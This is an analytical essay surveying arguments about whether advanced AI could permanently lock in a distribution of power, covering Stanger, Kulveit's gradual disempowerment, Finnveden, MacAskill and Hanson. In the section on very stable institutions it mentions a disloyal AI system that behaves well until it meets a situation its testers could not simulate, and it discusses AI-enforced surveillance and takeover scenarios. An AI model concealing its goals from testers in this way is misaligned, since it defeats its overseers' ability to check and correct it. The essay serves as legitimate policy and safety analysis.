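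The institute prefers a system of overlapping institutions, an idea it draws partly from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. Around Valencia, for example, a higher tribunal settles disputes between the farmers who run the canals. In medicine, a licensing body could refuse to approve doctors who relied on an unsafe AI system, and an insurer could charge those doctors more. An AI company would then have to satisfy several authorities and could not gain control by winning over just one.

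This would limit how companies use their power, but the Cosmos Institute accepts that it would not change who builds the strongest models. A reader commenting on the essay raises another good objection, that members of a profession may call an AI system unsafe because it threatens their jobs. A medical body with a veto over AI might then be as hard to remove as the old German guilds were.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that AI companies are already making constitutional decisions. The same company trains a model, owns the computers that run it and can change the rules for its users. She recommends four principles:

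- **Tiering.** People have to prove who and where they are before they can use the most dangerous capabilities, while the rest stay open to everyone.
- **Privacy.** Operators can prove what software they are running without being able to see what users do with it.
- **Federation.** Local organisations such as libraries run their own systems and connect them through open protocols.
- **Portability.** Users can take their history and settings with them when they change provider.

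Stanger considers portability the most important, because people who can leave have some power over the provider. She also explains that owning the hardware may not be enough. If an AI agent runs on someone's laptop but the vendor can still change its permissions, the power stays with the vendor.

Tiering is difficult to combine with open weights. Nobody can check people's identities each time they use a model on their own machines, so the most dangerous models would have to remain closed, and somebody would have to decide which models those are. Stanger distrusts oversight bodies that the industry creates for itself, citing Facebook's Oversight Board, which Mark Zuckerberg did not consult before rewriting the company's rules on speech in January 2025. Stanger wants civil society to found and govern the new system.

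She estimates that a full federation would cost $50 to $75 billion over five years, or about 2 per cent of what the industry spends on infrastructure. This makes it affordable, but it would also have only roughly 2 per cent of the industry's computing power. It could serve the public well and still leave the strongest models with the companies that have them now.

The claim that dispersed power needs rules is partly factual, and it would be wrong if a large AI system stayed decentralised for decades with only a technical protocol to protect it. Stanger's stronger claim, that portability would shift power to users, could also be wrong. Many countries let people keep their phone number when they change mobile operator, yet a few large companies still dominate most of those markets. How much power is enough for ordinary users is a question of values.

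### People whose work is no longer needed

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power without a sudden takeover by AI or a dictator. Companies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each company or government has a reason to rely on people less. Those that keep relying on people may lose to competitors that don't. People would then have less money and fewer ways to influence politics, which would make it harder for them to reverse the change.

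Open weights would offer limited protection against this, because free access to a skill gives people very little bargaining power once the skill is no longer scarce. Suppose a translator loses her job to an AI system and then downloads an equally good model. She can still translate, but hardly anyone will pay her, because they can download the model too.

The history of mass armies gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues, because governments offered ordinary people more when they needed them as soldiers. Buterin makes the related point that soldiers can refuse orders. He credits human discretion with helping to open the Berlin Wall and warns that a dictator with an army of robots would not face this check.

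But people kept the vote after mass armies had gone, and pensioners are politically powerful in many democracies although most no longer work. These examples suggest that institutions can protect people who are not economically necessary, at least while elections still decide who governs. They are not a full answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because these societies still depended on the labour of most other adults.

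Barak offers a different reply to the claim that market forces will make people cede control to AI. He argues that the economy depends on what people value, and that people often value things because other people do. Some might pay more for a human teacher or musician even if a machine performed as well. It is hard to know how many jobs this would preserve.

Kulveit and colleagues make a forecast about AI and a causal claim about institutions. Rising wages and employment as AI systems became more capable would count against the forecast. The causal claim would be weaker if governments that no longer needed most people's labour or taxes remained just as responsive to their citizens. Oil-rich states are an imperfect test of this claim. Many are autocratic and fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Norway has remained democratic, but it was a democracy long before it found oil,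 and it still taxes its workers heavily.

### Whether it would be wrong to lock in dispersed power

Most people in this dispute treat dispersed power as desirable. Compared with a permanent dictatorship, it lets more people try different ways of living and correct their mistakes, because nobody can dominate everyone else. A rule that prevents any one company from controlling AI also leaves many other questions open.

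However, people can use dispersed power to oppress their neighbours. A permanent guarantee of local control for the American states, for example, would have prevented federal law from restoring Black Southerners' right to vote. The Cosmos Institute cites the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville on a subtler danger, that pressure to conform can make a decentralised community unfree.

Permanently dispersed power could also keep people from dealing with a shared problem, much as the Articles of Confederation let one state block a change that the others wanted. If Bostrom is right about vulnerable worlds, a similar inability to act could be catastrophic. Buterin's proposal for an emergency control on AI chips suggests that he wouldn't want power to be completely dispersed either.

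A locked-in dispersal of power would be more or less objectionable depending on who has the power and whether the people affected can change the arrangement. If five companies had equal shares of a market, power would be dispersed in one sense, but their customers might have no influence over any of them. Stanger's proposal for local AI systems includes a safeguard against lock-in. In her example, a county historical society's system would shut down after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it. A larger federation could use the same rule, though each renewal vote would also give its opponents a chance to replace it with something more centralised.

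## Arguments that advanced AI could make lock-in permanent

Constitutions, companies and armies have always depended on people, who change their minds and die. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, so that an institution or a distribution of power might last for millions of years. Nobody has built such an institution, so the evidence consists of arguments that it would be feasible, given what people know about computers, organisations and physics. Such arguments can show that nothing known rules out permanent lock-in, but not how likely it is, and a single overlooked obstacle could make them wrong.

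### Three steps to a very stable institution

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It examines what an institution would need in order to pursue the same goals for millions of years.

An institution trying to lock in its power permanently would need a record of its goals that never changes. A written constitution can last for centuries, but its writers can't be consulted about cases they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest instead storing a mind, either an AGI or a digital copy of a human brain, that could judge new cases.

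Computers can protect such a record by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose there are nine copies, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between daily checks. Correction fails only if the same bit changes in at least five copies between checks, which has a probability of about 126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵, or 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸. A record of a trillion bits would then have about one chance in 20 million of an uncorrected error in a million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy several.

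The institution would also need workers who pursue the recorded goals. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced AI system has the goals its designers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The AI would not have to be more capable than a person, and its goals would only have to be similar enough to the intended ones. It could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid competing systems.

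Even a loyal AI system might change its goals as it learns about the world, and error correction can't prevent this, because the computer would be working correctly. The institution could often reset its systems to a tested version. It could also run copies of the original mind to judge difficult cases, brief each copy differently and follow the majority. But resetting systems makes them less useful because they lose what they have learned, and a majority vote doesn't help if all the copies share a flaw. A disloyal system might also behave well until it met a situation that its testers could not simulate. As a last resort, the institution could ban any inquiry that might change its goals, or stop technological progress altogether.

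Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and arm it. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight, but nuclear-powered machines could run without it. To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign an AI guard to every person.

In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power comparable to that of a human brain. At that price, having an AI guard watch each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's economic output. But Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Two decades at the slower rate would reduce the cost to about $20 trillion a year. They think much less surveillance would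 probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, or from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space.

They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by giving up economic growth and new technology. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that stability for a trillion years is feasible.

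Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that anyone will build such an institution, and perhaps hardly anyone would want one that they could not later change. They also do not claim that it would have to be a tyranny, since it could prevent revolutions but let people change the system by voting. Their argument is much better at explaining how a dominant institution could keep its power than how it would gain it.

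The short lives of past regimes are only weak evidence against these arguments, because AI could remove some of the causes. It is unclear how much longer regimes would then last. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

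### Enforcement by AI and the state of technology

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes several ways in which values or power could persist after AGI. Some are governance arrangements that use AI for enforcement, while others depend on what technology makes possible.

| Mechanism | Works mainly through | How it could keep power in place |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | Governance | Police and military AIs refuse to break it |
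| AI-enforced treaty | Governance | Both sides' AIs obey it, and each side can check the other's |
| Global hegemon | Governance | No outside rival is strong enough to intervene |
| Immortality | Changes to people | The same rulers never have to hand over power |
| Designed successors | Changes to people | New people and AIs have the values their makers chose |
| Self-modification | Changes to people | People make their own beliefs unshakeable |
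| Technological maturity | Technology | No new invention upsets the existing order |
| Defence dominance | Technology | Attacking others costs too much |

A government could enforce a constitution by giving an AGI the goal of upholding it and building every military and police robot to obey that AGI. MacAskill compares consulting the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. The generals in Burma could ignore their constitution because soldiers obeyed them, but robots built this way would refuse orders that violated it. The same robots could serve a dictator equally well. AI would make whatever arrangement its controllers chose harder to break, but it would not determine who held power under that arrangement.

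A ruler might need almost no enforcement if he could create officials and citizens designed to support him. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. He adds that a dictator would not need to watch citizens who had been made to approve of him. Somebody would still have to control who may create new beings and with what values, so this form of lock-in also depends on the ruler's existing power.

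Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology. Inventions have often disturbed distributions of power, as machinery probably did in the cotton fields of the American South, and maturity would end disturbances of this kind. Power could still shift in other ways. A court broke up AT&T, for example, and voters can remove a government without new technology. It would also be hard to tell whether invention had ended or only paused for a long time.

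### Why defence dominance needs no enforcer

Suppose an attacker has to spend *k* pounds to overcome each pound a defender spends. If everyone spends all they have, a state with a share *s* of the world's resources can hold out against all the others combined when *ks* > 1 − *s*, which is the same as:

*s* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If attack and defence take equal resources, only a state with more than half of all resources is safe. If attack takes 9 times as much as defence, any state with more than 10 per cent is safe, and if it takes 99 times as much, any state with more than 1 per cent is. Each state then keeps what it has by defending itself, without needing a treaty to list the owners or a court to protect them. Defence dominance is therefore the clearest candidate for a way technology could fix a distribution of power without anyone enforcing a rule.

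Technology that makes defence easier than attack would preserve whatever distribution of power existed when it arrived. Buterin favours such technology because it can protect small communities, but it would also protect an empire that had already conquered them.

Even with defence dominance, the distribution of power among states on Earth could shift without any fighting, because economies can grow at different rates. If one economy grows by 2 per cent a year and another by 1 per cent, the ratio of the first's size to the second's increases 2.7-fold over a century. A slower-growing state could eventually fall below the share of power it needs to be safe. The distribution would be more stable if growth had also ended.

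MacAskill thinks that widespread settlement of space could make defence dominance permanent. If defending a star system were much easier than taking one, the first owners could keep theirs indefinitely, or trade them. Star systems might be allocated to whoever arrived first, to the highest bidders or according to an agreed plan. He estimates that sending small spacecraft throughout the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output, so the allocation could happen soon after AI transforms industry. A rule or a race would have to determine the initial allocation, but technology could then preserve it.

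New weapons could end defence dominance, as they ended the advantage of castles and trenches. MacAskill's argument therefore also depends on technological maturity, or at least an end to inventions that help attackers. Even then, an owner could lose power through a revolt, a bad bargain or a cyberattack. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about military threats, because a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a decentralised one.

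It is also uncertain whether defence would be easier in space. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describes a laser that could destroy the Earth in microseconds. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict a star's position well enough to hit it, but a target that deliberately changed course could escape. Between neighbouring stars, a target would have only a few years to move. Such an attack could eliminate a rival, though it would win no territory.

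Analysts disagree about whether attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the common belief that they do a misperception. The title of *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), on the strategy of the US Space Force, suggests the opposite. This dispute over existing satellites is a reason not to be very confident about the balance between attack and defense for distant star systems.

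### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could make temporary power permanent by repeatedly extending it. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can secure their position for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". AI might also give leaders a reason to try this, because it could compress centuries of upheaval into their lifetimes.

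Whether the leaders reach permanent lock-in depends on their risk of failure, for which MacAskill gives no figures. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first term, and each term is twice as long as the one before. The table compares three ways in which the risk might develop:

| Risk in successive terms | Chance of surviving 10 terms (10,230 years) | Chance of surviving 20 terms (about 10 million years) | Chance of surviving forever |
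|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | 12% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Longer terms are therefore not enough for permanent lock-in. The risk in each term must also shrink fast enough that all the future risks add up to a finite total. Halving the risk each term would achieve this, but dividing the original 10 per cent by the number of the term would not. Without such a decline, lock-in could still last far too long to dismiss as temporary. At a constant 10 per cent risk per term, the leaders would have a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten million years.

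However, even a constant risk per term is a demanding assumption, because each term is longer than the last. The risk per year would have to fall from about 1 per cent in the first term to about 1 in 50,000 in the tenth. If the risk per term halved each time, the risk per year would have to fall to about 1 in 26 million in the tenth. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century, or roughly 1 in a million per year. Machines might survive disasters that people would not, but the leaders would also have to be that safe from rebellion and their own mistakes.

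MacAskill suggests that the American founders' values may already have reached something like escape velocity. Liberal ideas have survived in modified form for 250 years, and could last much longer if the United States builds AI-enforced institutions around them. This would be a case of values lasting without the same people staying in power, since control of the American government has changed hands many times.

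The same process could also delay lock-in. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes that the leading country could pause the development of advanced AI for one month, then decide whether it needed longer. A temporary world constitution could last for a year before countries renegotiated it. But a body with the power to extend a pause could use that power to prolong its own rule.

Finnveden and colleagues make a different argument that some form of lock-in will eventually happen. If a society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, the chance that it has done so is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argues similarly that societies opposed to lock-in would keep getting chances to change their minds, while a society that favoured it might need only a few years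 to bring it about. This argument assumes that permanent states are possible and that the yearly risk does not fall towards zero. Even if it is right, it gives no reason to expect that the people who hold power today will keep it.

### Hanson's criticism

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the book confuses two possible processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world. In the other, competition among many groups gradually makes the most successful values the most common, without anyone taking over.

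Hanson doubts that immortality would lead to either fixed values or a takeover. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but people keep changing it, and it stops working well as the systems around it change. This is a good objection to any argument that infers permanent goals from perfect copying alone. *AGI and Lock-in* offers an answer, which is that an institution could keep restoring the original version, but this works best if the institution also stops the world around it from changing.

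He is also sceptical that one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. Karnofsky takes this possibility more seriously, and thinks that if AI made research explosively fast, a lead of a few months could be worth several centuries of progress at today's speed. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by a few months and are still useful for many tasks, but under Karnofsky's assumption the same gap could leave their users almost powerless.

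MacAskill's later essay relies less on a sudden takeover. In it, a single country could lock in its own constitution, several could agree on a treaty, or a balance among many powers could last if defence is easier than attack. This answers part of Hanson's criticism, although he could still ask why each country's AI systems would keep the same goals.

Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end an otherwise permanent arrangement, but expect no contact for billions of years. The objection therefore weakens the claim that lock-in could last forever, but hardly affects the claim that it could last for millions of years.

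Hanson's warning about central authority matters sooner. In the book, MacAskill favours limits on competition between countries and a long period of reflection before anyone makes irreversible choices. Hanson thinks an authority strong enough to impose these would itself be likely to cause lock-in. A world without such an authority has less protection against a conqueror, so there is some risk of lock-in with or without one.

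### Whether competition rewards those who keep changing

An institution that resets its workers and bans new ideas may fall behind rivals that keep learning. If it had 90 per cent of the world's resources and grew by 1 per cent a year, rivals that had the other 10 per cent and grew by 2 per cent a year would catch up after about 220 years.

A dominant institution could avoid being outcompeted by suppressing its rivals before they grew. It might also keep its goals fixed while improving everything else, because an AI system whose goal is to preserve a religion could be as good at engineering as one whose goal is to make money. Competition is therefore a weak objection to permanent lock-in if one power already controls the world, but a much stronger one if several powers compete and some have to stop learning to keep their goals. If defence were easier than attack, the slower powers could still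 survive, but only if their rivals' new inventions did not overcome that advantage.

Karnofsky thinks military competition is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He adds that its results might be predictable. If the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings usually win, they could eventually populate most of the galaxy. Competition would then lock in the kind of being that holds power, even though individual rulers would keep losing power, much as Dafoe's theory predicts for states.

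### Whether the effects wash out

People who think the effects of present actions "wash out" over very long periods often make an exception for human extinction. MacAskill replies that extinction is less exceptional than it seems. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if no intelligent life evolved again on Earth, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, not whether anyone does. People who think it matters in the long run whether humans or AI systems are in charge already accept that who holds power can have lasting effects.

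MacAskill's reply shows that the usual exception for extinction is hard to defend, but someone could still accept that the effects of almost everything, including extinction, fade over time. Constant change in the past does not settle whether that is true. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The comparison assumes that history has a stable state it can reach, which the arguments about AI and defence dominance are meant to establish.

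If a few companies or states used AI to stay in power for 10,000 years and then lost power, their effect on the distant future might well disappear. But their rule would still have lasted longer than any constitution, treaty or dynasty in history.
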